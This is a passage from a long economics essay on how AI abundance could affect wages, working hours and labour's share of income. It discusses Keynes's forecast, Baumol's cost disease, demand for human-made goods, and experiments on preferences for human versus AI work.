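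Whether pay falls before machines can do everything depends on how easily they can stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that if people become 1 per cent more expensive relative to AI, firms use about 2 per cent more AI for each person. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds two thresholds. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers the wage only if it is above about 3. Edhan and Hellman find the same higher threshold for labour income. (It is one divided by the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, about a third.)

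When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is between 1 and 3, adding machines raises wages but lowers workers' share of income. For a machine that can fully replace a person, the elasticity is far above 3, so adding more of them lowers wages unless buildings, equipment and other capital grow as well. In Restrepo's model, wages level off instead of falling because nothing is in fixed supply.

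The labour share is the easiest of the three to predict, since it falls in all these models once machines can replace people completely and keep multiplying, but how soon it would fall is much less clear. In Restrepo's model, labour's share can't exceed the compute needed to replace everybody divided by the sum of that amount and all the compute in the economy. Restrepo puts the world's compute at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain, the world's compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold before this limit fell to one half. If compute doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years. It would take a little over six years if replacing a person took only 10¹³ operations a second, the upper estimate Bara uses for language-model reasoning.

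## Wants beyond subsistence and whether they run out

Comparative advantage keeps people in work only while compute is too scarce to do everything worth doing. How long that lasts depends partly on how much people want. If people stopped wanting more, machines could eventually supply everything they wanted and have capacity to spare. The case for lasting labour demand assumes that people will keep wanting more, because their wants go far beyond subsistence. Keynes expected those wants to be more or less satisfied by 2030.

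### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others. He accepted that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon meet their absolute needs well enough to prefer putting their energy into something other than earning.

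Keynes expected living standards in the richest countries to rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years, provided there were no major wars and little population growth. People might then work three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week. He suggested even that much mainly because he thought most people would be unhappy with nothing to do, and he wanted the remaining work shared as widely as possible. He expected some people to keep pursuing wealth, but thought others would no longer feel obliged to applaud them.

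In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) compares the forecast with what happened to British men. The weekly figures are averages over the whole year, including holidays, for men who have not retired.

| | 1931 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output per person (1931 = 1) | 1 | 4 to 8 | just over 5 |
| Paid work, hours a week | 48 | 15 | 35 |
| Leisure and housework, hours a week | 64 | 97 | 77 |

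Keynes was right about output but greatly overestimated how far working hours would fall. American figures in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) show a similar pattern. Output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, so Keynes's forecast looked reasonable for forty years. The decline then stopped, and the week was still 38.5 hours in 2012. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers all private payroll jobs, including part-time ones, averaged 34.4 hours in October 2026.

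Keynes's prediction about working hours holds up better when measured over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5 per cent of his remaining waking hours in paid work. By 2011 this had fallen to 22.8 per cent, and expected hours of leisure and housework had risen by 58 per cent, probably more than Keynes would have predicted. Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, estimates that a 20-year-old student today will average about 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930.

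But about 70 per cent of the extra time in Crafts's figures comes in retirement, and retirements grew longer mostly because men lived longer. Keynes, by contrast, had in mind people deciding that they had enough.

### Why people kept working

Higher pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. If pay doubles from $20 to $40 an hour, someone who worked 40 hours a week can earn the same $800 in 20. But each hour off now costs $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Keynes seems to have assumed that the first effect would be much stronger.

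Friedman's main explanation for why working hours stopped falling is that most Americans never got the rise in income that Keynes predicted. Median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year over the following four decades, as more of the gains went to people at the top. Hours stopped falling at about the time this growth slowed. Work also became more pleasant as people left farms for offices, but that change was well under way before the 1970s, so it can't easily explain a sudden halt.

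The timing supports Friedman, but if people work less once they are rich enough, the best-paid should have cut their hours most. In Britain, highly educated men did more paid work in 2014 than in 1974, and by then they worked longer than men with little education. They could also expect 5.5 more years of retirement, so some may have been working to pay for it.

Friedman's other explanations are that people get used to what they have, that they compare themselves with others, and that some luxuries become necessities once everybody else owns them. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930. Today, someone without one is cut off from most other people, and someone without a car may struggle to get to work in a city built for cars.

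Long working weeks are therefore weaker evidence of endless wants than they seem. A lawyer who works 60 hours a week to afford a second home may well have wants that never run out, but we learn very little about whether wants run out from a shop assistant who works 40 hours to pay the rent.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. Someone who makes this mistake would conclude that if a new machine lets 50 lamp makers do the work of 100, the other 50 must lose their jobs for good. But buyers may want more lamps now that lamps are cheaper, or spend the savings on something else the 50 workers can make.

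This proves that the 50 workers could find other work, but not that they will. Keynes worried about machines without committing the fallacy. He defined technological unemployment as what happens when ways of saving labour outrun "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He expected the problem to be temporary, but his definition doesn't guarantee that.

Friedman notes that the reassuring view of history assumes new uses for labour appear at least as fast as machines remove the old ones. Cars put saddlers and stable boys out of work but created jobs for mechanics and petrol station attendants. New work has appeared fast enough so far, though no economic law guarantees that it will. Susskind argues that machines may also be better than people at the new work.

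New work can also be badly paid. Friedman describes the economist James Meade's 1965 prediction that automated industries would need few workers, and that everyone else would compete for jobs as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids to the machines' owners. The amount of work isn't fixed in this future and everybody may have a job, but Meade still thought it a hideous prospect.

### Shorter hours instead of fewer jobs

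The number of hours each person works isn't fixed either. The American economist Dean Baker (2026) makes this point against people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang*. In Common Dreams' *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, he argues that productivity has been growing for more than 200 years and that "we shorten work hours" in response. If machines double what an hour of work produces and people want no more than before, 100 workers can each work 20 hours a week instead of 40, and nobody has to lose a job. Western Europeans have taken more of their productivity gains as shorter hours than Americans have, and Baker puts their average work year at roughly 20 per cent shorter.

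The economist Alex Tabarrok makes a similar argument in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026). Cutting the working week from five days to three removes 40 per cent of work, just as 40 per cent unemployment would. Tabarrok estimates that people spent about 30 per cent of their lives working in 1870 and spend about 10 per cent today. He would be delighted if AI cut that to 5 per cent.

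Forty per cent unemployment and a three-day week cut total working time by the same amount, but they affect pay differently. With 40 per cent unemployment, 60 workers in every 100 earn a full week's pay and 40 earn nothing. With a three-day week, all 100 earn three days' pay, which is 40 per cent less than before. Hourly pay would have to rise by two thirds to make up the difference. Higher productivity could pay for such a rise, but workers don't always get one. By Friedman's figures, the average hourly wage of American workers below supervisor level, adjusted for inflation, fell from $21.23 in 1973 to $20.13 in 2013.

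Employers also influence how many hours people work. Fortune reports that AI has cut some work from eight hours to as little as two, but that executives aren't giving staff the time off. Some people also work fewer hours than they want. In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4.8 million Americans who worked part time because their employers had cut their hours or because they couldn't find full-time jobs. Another 22.7 million worked part time for other reasons, such as family or study.

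Baker is right that less work need not mean mass unemployment, because the remaining hours can be shared out. But sharing them only helps if buyers still want a fair number of hours of human work and will pay a decent rate for them.

### How spending changes as people get richer

So far, people have mostly used higher incomes to buy different things. In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel found that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food than richer ones, a pattern now called Engel's law. Rich families usually spend more on food in total, but a family with ten times the income doesn't eat ten times as much.

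Income elasticity measures how strongly spending on a good responds to income. If prices stay the same and a 1 per cent rise in income raises spending on a good by half a per cent, the good's income elasticity is 0.5. As income rises, a good's share of the budget shrinks if its elasticity is below one and grows if it is above one.

*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), a study of how economies move from farming to factories to services, provides the standard recent estimates of how the average American household's demand responds to income. The figures in the 2020 draft are 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. (Strictly, these measure the response to total spending, which is close to income for most households.) The table applies them to an imaginary household that can spend 10 per cent more.

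| | Before | After | Share of budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food at home | $12,000 | $12,444 | 12% → 11.3% |
| Manufactured goods | $27,000 | $29,241 | 27% → 26.6% |
| Services | $61,000 | $68,320 | 61% → 62.1% |

The shift is small, but over a century it can move most workers out of farming. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that farms employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2 per cent now, although they produce more food. Better machinery alone would not have caused that fall. If each farm worker had produced ten times as much and people had wanted ten times as much food, farms would have needed as many workers as before.

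### Income effects and price effects

When machines make food cheaper, workers can move into services for two reasons. One is the income effect, in which people become richer and want more services relative to food. The other is the price effect, in which services become more expensive relative to food and take a larger share of spending if buyers don't cut back on them much.

Whether the price effect or the income effect is larger matters a good deal, because the price effect works only if services stay harder to automate than other things. The income effect would continue even if machines made everything cheaper at the same rate.

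To separate them, Comin and colleagues combined survey data on American and Indian households with data on jobs, prices and consumption in 39 countries since the late 1940s. A simplified version of the equation for countries is

log(*L*/*L*ₘ) = (1 − *σ*) × log(*p*/*p*ₘ) + (1 − *σ*)(*ε* − 1) × log *C* + constant.

Here *L* and *p* are jobs and prices in either farming or services, *L*ₘ and *p*ₘ are jobs and prices in manufacturing, and *C* is an index of real consumption per person. *σ* measures how readily buyers switch to whatever gets cheaper, and *ε* measures how strongly demand grows with income, with its value for manufacturing set to one. The first term is the price effect and the second is the income effect. The constant differs between countries, so it captures lasting differences between them, such as Dutch and Ghanaian tastes.

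One set of estimates puts *σ* at 0.57, and *ε* at 0.02 for farming and 1.17 for services. With these values, doubling *C* while prices stay the same cuts farm jobs per manufacturing job by about a quarter and raises service jobs per manufacturing job by about 5 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in the relative price of services raises service jobs per manufacturing job by about 4 per cent. Income still mattered more overall, because consumption changed much more than relative prices did.

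According to Imas's summary, income effects explain over 75 per cent of the shift between sectors. The 2020 draft gives figures, relative to manufacturing, of 98 per cent for farming and 73 per cent for services. These are shares of the changes within countries that the model predicts. The model's predictions, including the constants, account for only 57 per cent of the variation in service jobs relative to manufacturing jobs.

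The study also found no sign that the taste for services weakens as people get richer. American households above and below the median income had similar values of *ε*, and so did richer and poorer countries. This is some evidence that wants won't run out, though abundance could make people far richer than anyone in the data.

The elasticity of 1.20 for services doesn't measure demand for human work, because the household data put housing, utilities and television subscriptions in the same category as health care and restaurant meals. A family that gets richer and moves to a larger flat spends more on services, but most of the extra rent may go to the landowner rather than to workers. However, Imas cites research by Joachim Hubmer in which richer households do favour labour-intensive purchases.

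### Baumol's cost disease

The price effect is also known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. For example, in an imaginary economy of 100 workers, half make mugs and half cut hair. Each produces one mug or one haircut an hour, and people always buy one mug for every haircut. Then the mug factories become ten times more productive.

| Per hour | At first | Mugs 10 times easier to make | Haircuts 10 times easier too |
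| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mugs and haircuts (of each) | 50 | 91 | 500 |
| Factory workers | 50 | 9 | 50 |
| Hairdressers | 50 | 91 | 50 |
| Price of a haircut, in mugs | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Hairdressers are no faster than before, but a haircut now costs ten mugs. If it cost less, hairdressers would leave to earn more making mugs. So 91 per cent of spending goes to haircuts, the part of the economy that hasn't improved. This is called a disease because it makes services such as schools and hospitals look ever more expensive, but people in the example are better off, with 82 per cent more mugs and haircuts than at first.

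In the middle column, workers gain 41 hairdressing jobs when the factories are automated, but only because machines can't cut hair. In the last column, hairdressing improves as much as the factories do, and the extra jobs disappear. If machines could make mugs and cut hair without human help, people could have as much of both as they liked without employing anybody.

Pay also rises in the middle column because hairdressers could work in a factory instead. If the factories needed no workers, all 100 workers might become hairdressers, but no other employer would be competing to hire them.

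### Three kinds of want

People can want more of a good they already have, a new kind of good, or something valuable to them because other people lack it. The first kind of want runs out. Someone with two washing machines has little use for a third, and even a very rich person can eat only so much. People can keep spending on better food long after they stop wanting more of it, but an elasticity of 0.37 suggests that this slows down too.

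New kinds of goods are harder to predict. Friedman mentions a classroom exercise in which students choose between a sum to spend on goods from the 1902 Sears catalogue and a smaller sum to spend on anything available now. A student who takes the smaller sum values things that nobody in 1902 could have listed. People probably get their fill of each new good eventually. Comin and colleagues estimate that in 2000 manufactured goods were still a luxury in Tanzania, with an elasticity of 1.15, but a necessity in the Netherlands, with an elasticity of 0.95. Wants for new goods will run out only if people stop inventing things worth having, and AI seems more likely to speed up invention than to stop it.

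One limit is time. A person who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week, and watching a film or learning the violin uses some of them. A richer person can buy better films and a better violin, but doesn't have time to enjoy a hundred times as many films or instruments.

Keynes's relative needs are the third kind, and they may never run out for society as a whole. Economists call many of the things that meet them positional goods. If 100 families want the ten houses with a sea view, 90 will be disappointed no matter how rich they all become. Imas adds that people will pay more for something just because others can't have it, a claim he and a colleague tested in experiments.

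A want that never runs out may still create no jobs. If 100 families are competing for ten houses and all become twice as rich, they can bid twice as much for the same houses. The sellers collect the money, but builders, cleaners and estate agents have no more work than before. Positional wants create jobs only when people compete for something that takes human work, such as a suit from a famous tailor.

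### From endless wants to paid work

An essay on Econlib, an economics website, makes the optimistic argument that human ingenuity and desire "know no bounds", so people will find new ways to satisfy new desires "and we will continue to work". One example is the washing machine, which freed women from hours of laundry, and many of them used the time to take jobs and pay for other things their families wanted.

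Those women found employers because no machine could do the jobs they took. Even if people always want something more, the next thing they want might be a faster computer, a drug designed by AI or a larger garden, all of which machines or landowners could supply. If the share of spending that pays for human work fell from 60 per cent to 3 per cent, workers would earn half as much in total even if total spending grew tenfold.

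In Ide and Talamàs's model, people lose their jobs when there is enough compute for every project worth trying. If people's wants never run out, there may always be another project, and even a person who is worse than the machines at everything can still be useful.

The pay depends on how much that next project is worth. If the most valuable work the machines have left undone is worth 50 cents an hour to buyers, a person can earn at most 50 cents an hour doing it. The cost of having a machine do the same work also caps the pay, unless buyers care who does it.

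## Goods wanted because a person provides them

Some buyers care who does the work. A football fan with a ticket to a cup final would be annoyed to find two teams of robots on the pitch, even if the robots played better. The economist Philip Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic goods" for goods and services that buyers want partly because a person provides them.

Most of what people make today isn't in this category. Factory workers, dockers and shelf stackers all handle a supermarket mug, but the buyer wouldn't mind if none of them had touched it. Those workers have jobs because machines can't yet do everything they do, or can't do it as cheaply.

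### A test for human-intrinsic goods

One way to identify these goods is to ask whether the buyer would pay less on learning that a machine had produced an identical result. The results must be identical because some buyers prefer a person only for the quality of the work. For example, a patient who avoids an AI doctor for fear of a wrong diagnosis wants accuracy, and would switch once the AI was more accurate. The answers below are guesses, and buyers would differ.

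| Purchase | The machine's version | Would the buyer pay less? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concert | A robot plays the same notes with the same gestures | Most people would |
| Haircut | The same cut in the same time | Only people who enjoy the chat |
| Medical diagnosis | An equally accurate answer | Probably few people |
| Taxi ride | An equally safe and quick trip | Few, and some might pay more |
| Handmade chair | The same chair, down to the chisel marks | People who wanted it handmade, but not people who just liked the look |

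One purchase can include both kinds of work. A patient may be happy for a machine to find a tumour but want a person to break the news. In that case, only breaking the news is human-intrinsic, and it may take up little of a doctor's week.

For pay, what matters is how much less the buyer would pay. If we call that difference the human premium, then

highest price for the human version = price of the machine version + human premium.

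Suppose a machine-made chair sells for $60, and a buyer would pay $100 more for an identical one made by a joiner. The joiner can charge at most $160. If the wood costs $40 and the chair takes ten hours, the joiner earns at most $12 an hour. If machine-made chairs and wood both became free, the joiner could still charge up to $100, or $10 an hour, but could not charge anything if the buyer would not pay extra for a joiner's work.

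So a preference for human work can protect pay even when compute is plentiful, but $10 an hour is little to live on. The joiner would earn far more if richer buyers offered a premium of $1,000.

### Why people might prefer a person

Susskind calls such tastes "preference limits" to automation and says people have them for reasons of aesthetics, achievement or empathy. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel have an aesthetic reason, since they admire the ceiling partly because a person painted it. Columbia Business School describes five studies that give this some support. People felt less awe at art with an AI label, and in turn less empathy. The researchers suspect that people search less hard for meaning in a picture if they think no human meant anything by it.

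Chess is the standard example of achievement. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and wondered whether tournaments and sponsors would survive if the best player was a machine. They did, and by late 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972, even though no human could beat a good program any more. Spectators want to see how well a person can play, which a stronger program doesn't show them.

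Machines play the game much better than people do, but they still don't draw the crowds. This is about the clearest evidence there is that audiences want to watch people. It is much weaker evidence that this preference can support many jobs. Two players can entertain ten million viewers as easily as ten thousand, and viewers mostly want to watch the best players in the world, so the ten-thousandth best has trouble making a living from the game however popular it gets.

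Work that requires empathy could employ many more people, since a carer can sit with only one dying patient at a time. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it too. AI can already do much of the understanding, but some patients may want a companion who can share their distress.

It is easy to overestimate how much work is like this. Many customers now use automated checkouts and tax software, even though cashiers were friendly and accountants were reassuring. They wanted to pay for their shopping or file a tax return, and did not insist on a person.

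### Imas's relational sector

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas bases a forecast of the labour market on this preference for human providers. He defines the relational sector as the part of the economy that sells human-intrinsic goods, and he includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, hotel staff, tailors and performers. He answers the common objection that not everybody can be an artist by saying that most of this work requires only someone whose involvement makes the product feel personal.

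The argument has four steps:

1. AI makes commodities cheap. A commodity, in this sense, is a product whose value has nothing to do with who made it.
2. Cheap commodities make people richer, and richer people shift their spending towards goods with a high income elasticity, as Comin and colleagues found.
3. Relational goods have a high income elasticity, because part of their appeal lies in having what others want and can't get.
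4. Spending and workers therefore move into the relational sector, much as workers once moved off the farms.

The third step draws on René Girard, a literary scholar who argued that people want things largely because other people want them. Like Keynes's relative needs, such wants may never run out.

As evidence, Imas points to American household spending in 2022. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

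Imas claims only that labour in rich countries will move into the relational sector as commodities get cheap. Labour's share of total income might still fall, though he doesn't expect it to reach zero. He is more worried about poorer countries whose income comes from making commodities for richer ones.

The third step works much better for some relational jobs than for others. A collector may want a painting partly because nobody else can have it, but hardly anyone wants a nurse for that reason. For nurses, Imas argues instead that a person's attention and warmth are part of the service. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why spending on nursing should keep growing as people get richer, since a patient can have enough attention. Nurses, teachers and carers also far outnumber artists and bespoke tailors, so most relational jobs depend on the argument about attention and warmth,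 which Girard's work doesn't support.

### Experiments on exclusivity

Imas and Madarász (2023) tested whether people value a thing more because others can't have it, in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. In one experiment, 118 people who had earned $15 for another task could buy a custom T-shirt. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone whose figure was higher bought the shirt at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by understating what the shirt was worth to them.

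In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die and publicly barred between one and three people from buying. The median figure was $2.50 when everybody could buy and $5 when some people couldn't.

The effect was smaller in a later experiment, in which 100 people could buy a print of a painting by one of the researchers. They would pay a median of $4 if everybody could buy the print, and $6 if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could.

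Whether the people who missed out wanted the print also mattered. In an experiment with 446 people, each participant belonged to a group of four and knew that some of the other three might lose the chance to buy it. If the others wanted the print at least as much as the participant did, the average bid rose from $3.67 when one of them might miss out to $4.35 when all three might. If the others wanted it less, the number who might miss out made no significant difference to bids.

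These are good experiments, with real money and real goods, and they support Girard's idea. But they didn't compare human work with machine work, and a T-shirt doesn't have to be hand-sewn to be exclusive. A company could presumably create the same feeling by having a robot make only a hundred handbags.

In Imas's newer work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints described as made with varying degrees of AI involvement. Imas reports that being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to the value of an AI-generated one. He thinks people see anything AI helped to make as reproducible, however few copies exist.

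Suppose a human-made print and an AI-generated print were each worth $100 as one of many copies. As the only copy, the human-made print would be worth $144 and the AI print $121, a human premium of $23, or 19 per cent of the AI print's value. The true premium could be larger or smaller, because the prints' starting values can't be worked out from the two percentage increases. AI-generated prints also gained value from exclusivity, so a machine's owner could still profit from selling one-offs.

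A famous maker can add far more than 19 per cent. In 2013 the street artist Banksy had a stall in Central Park sell original canvases without naming the artist. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy*, the first two sold for $30 each, although each was worth at least $150,000. But nearly all of that gap is a premium for Banksy, since an unknown human painter would also have got about $30.

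### Ratings and payments

People fairly consistently think less of creative work if they believe AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower if they thought AI had written it or helped write it. The penalty appeared across different kinds of writing, and several attempts to reduce it failed.

*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) likewise found that people valued a picture less when it was labelled as AI-made than when the same picture was labelled as human-made. Columbia Business School puts the total sample at 2,965. However, the human label raised a picture's value only by contrast with AI art. People who saw a piece without any mention of AI didn't value it more highly than usual, according to a separate Columbia Business School article. This might help artists under abundance,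 since there would be plenty of AI art to compare theirs with.

The test for a human-intrinsic good is whether buyers would pay less for it if a person didn't provide it. Low ratings don't show this, because people give up nothing by rating a story poorly. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment that came close to this test. In it, 654 people assessed a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI, and said how much money they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The experiment gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully.

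Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much for the ending. Stuff (2025) reports that almost 40 per cent said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

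One experiment with one story can't show that the human premium is zero. It could have missed a small premium, and someone halfway through a story may want the ending no matter who wrote it. But the experiment is still a strong reason not to assume that people would pay more for what they rate more highly.

### When buyers can't tell

Evidence from actual markets is less encouraging for human creators. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg and Lam studied 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers on an online marketplace that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. They found that weaker sellers lost out and concluded that AI images were substitutes for human ones. That makes sense, since someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a company website is unlikely to care who made it.

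Audiences may be less loyal to human illustrators than those illustrators would expect. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, find that illustrations on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share their work, received fewer bookmarks after an AI launch. Artists who drew characters that were also popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. Bookmarks are free, so they measure attention and not willingness to pay, but many artists need attention to make a living.

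Buyers who want human work may also fail to recognise it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were made by people and which by AI. AI had made 26 of them. The median participant got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

People were also 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. This was equally true of AI and human pictures. Even among those who most disliked AI art, about a third or more chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. Perhaps people like a picture more if they think a person made it, or perhaps they take their enjoyment as a sign of a human artist; the data fit both explanations.

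A seller can charge the premium for human-made goods without hiring a human. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) calls human authorship a "credence" attribute, meaning one that buyers can't reliably judge from the product itself, and argues for systems that verify it. It also concedes that there isn't yet good evidence that buyers will keep paying more for human work.

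Fakes would hurt honest workers too. If the chair buyer thinks that half of all "handmade" chairs come from machines, a handmade label is worth only half the premium, or $50. The joiner can then charge at most $110, and earns $7 an hour after paying for wood, down from $12.

Hairdressers and nurses don't need to prove that a person is doing the work, because the customer can see who is doing it. This will hold at least until robots can pass for people.

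### Buyers who prefer the machine

The human premium can also be negative, when buyers will pay more to avoid a human provider. In San Francisco in spring 2025, Waymo's driverless rides cost more on average than Uber or Lyft rides, and people still bought them. Some passengers may have wanted a steadier driver or a ride without small talk. Others may have been drawn by the novelty, which will wear off.

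Chen and colleagues cite research in which people welcomed algorithmic advice in some areas but resisted algorithms for tasks they saw as subjective, and quickly gave up on algorithms they had seen make a mistake.

Some therapy clients may find it easier to tell a shameful secret to a chatbot, which can't think less of them, even though therapy seems like work for which buyers would insist on a person. Chatbots are also cheap and available at three in the morning, which would attract users even if everyone preferred talking to a human. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence of whether clients prefer them to human therapists.

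### Starbucks and the caring professions

Imas opens his essay with Starbucks, which had spent years automating its coffee-making and trying to run its shops with fewer staff. The company decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer.

Some of the improvement may have come from the chairs and ceramic cups rather than the baristas. Extra staff also shorten queues and keep tables clean, and customers who liked those things might be just as happy with a machine that provided them. The automation that Starbucks cut back couldn't hold a conversation. Gijs, a blogger who broadly agrees with Imas, asks whether a humanoid robot that chatted to customers and wrote notes on their cups would do as well. Nobody has tested this. A test would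 need two sets of similar shops with the same prices, seats and waiting times, one with human baristas and the other with robots that were equally good company.

Employment in care and education is weak evidence for the same reason. Imas notes that the more relational parts of the American economy, including care, education, hospitality and local services, employ nearly 50 million people. Many of their customers surely value human contact. But no machine can yet get a frail patient safely out of bed, wash them and notice that they seem confused, or look after a room of toddlers. Hospitals and nurseries would therefore need human staff even if nobody preferred them.

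Rich households' spending is ambiguous for the same reason. A family that pays for private tutors may want a human teacher, or it may want the best teaching available, which until recently only a human could provide.

Patients and pupils often don't pay for their care or teaching themselves. A government or an insurer usually does, and it may care more about the cost than about whether a person provides the service.

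Even a strong preference for human carers might support fewer jobs than it seems to. Suppose patients want a person for only two hours of a nurse's eight-hour shift, and machines can do the rest. One nurse could then do the human part of four nurses' jobs. All four would stay employed only if patients wanted four times as much human attention and somebody paid for it.

Pay also depends on how many people want to do the work. The human premium sets the most a carer can charge, but competition can push pay well below it. The median American home health or personal care aide earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025, though many families would say a good one is worth far more. Gijs makes the same point about bakers. People want only so much artisanal bread, so if everyone who lost a job to AI opened a bakery, prices would fall until some had to close.

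### Whether the taste would last

Restrepo replies to the argument from human touch that enough compute could outweigh the value of that touch. For example, a client might value an hour with a therapist at $100, of which $60 is for the help and $40 is for the therapist's being a person. An equally helpful machine is worth $60 to the client. If more compute makes its help worth $110, the client will choose the machine at the same price, even though they would still prefer a person if the help were equally good. In Restrepo's model, human touch raises the amount of compute needed to replace a person, but that amount is still finite.

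Better machines could plausibly lead people to give up human providers in medicine, where a cure is worth more than a kind manner. This is much less plausible in chess. Programs have been getting stronger for decades without giving spectators a reason to abandon human players, because spectators want to watch people play.

Other goods may have little room for improvement. Gijs doubts that even the best robot could make bread much better than a good human baker's, but compute could still make the bread cheaper. Gijs pays about 15 Singapore dollars for a sourdough loaf, and might stop buying it if a robot bakery sold an equally good one for about half the price.

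Tastes can also change. Susskind doubts that many people would still want a human doctor or judge if machines became much better at the work. He also suggests that people might come to prefer machine-made art, out of wonder at a system that could draw on the experience of everyone who has ever lived.

People might pay more for a human-made chair because they like human work or because they dislike AI work. The difference matters because a dislike based on today's clumsy AI could fade as the machines improve, while a liking for human work need not. In a study described by MIT Sloan, "Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion", people favoured human-made content once they knew its source but showed no aversion to AI content. This is mildly encouraging for human workers, although all the evidence so far comes from people who grew up before capable AI existed.

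People already buy machine-made art. In November 2024 a portrait of the computing pioneer Alan Turing made by the robot Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million. The buyer was probably paying partly for novelty, and robot portraits will be harder to sell once they are common.

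## Whether a taste for human work keeps labour's share of income high

Even a weak taste for human work could give workers nearly all of an economy's income if machines made everything else plentiful enough. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, sets out this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) but explains why he doesn't expect it to hold. Labour's share of income affects how unequal the future will be, but wages could rise or fall in absolute terms whatever happens to the share.

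### How labour could end up with nearly everything

Trammell imagines people who consume only machine-made goods, *K*, and human work, *L*. Their satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)),

where *e* is about 2.718. Each part starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling, which is ten for machine-made goods and one for human work.

This hardly favours human work. People with enough machine-made goods can reach ten out of a maximum of eleven units of satisfaction without dealing with another person. They also value the first bit of human work only a tenth as much as the first bit of machine-made goods.

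But prices depend on what one more unit adds, which is why water is cheap even though nobody can live without it. Another unit of machine-made goods adds 10*e*^(−*K*), which shrinks quickly as *K* grows. Another unit of human work adds *e*^(−*L*). Building machines doesn't create more people, so we can hold *L* at 1. Another unit of human work then adds about 0.37 however large *K* gets. If we measure all prices in units of human work, spending on human work is 1.

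| Machine-made goods, *K* | Price of one unit | Spending on all of them | Labour's share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles and their price falls by a factor of about 150, so people spend almost nothing on them. At *K* = 10, these goods provide 94 per cent of people's satisfaction but account for only 1 per cent of their spending. If machine output grew by 10 per cent a year, labour's share would rise from 12 to 99 per cent in about 17 years.

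The exact numbers, ten and one, don't matter much. If the amount of human work stays fixed, labour's share eventually approaches 100 per cent with any ceiling on what machine-made goods can offer. In the borderline case there is no ceiling, each doubling of the quantity of machine-made goods exactly halves the value of an additional one, and the shares of income don't change.

Human work is also a luxury in this example. When *K* is 5, someone with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buys no human work. Someone with an average budget spends about half of it on human work, and an enormously rich person spends about five sixths of theirs.

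### Why standard growth models leave this out

In Restrepo's model, as in most others, labour's share falls to zero once machines can do everything. Trammell thinks two simplifications in such models make the case for a high share look weaker than it is.

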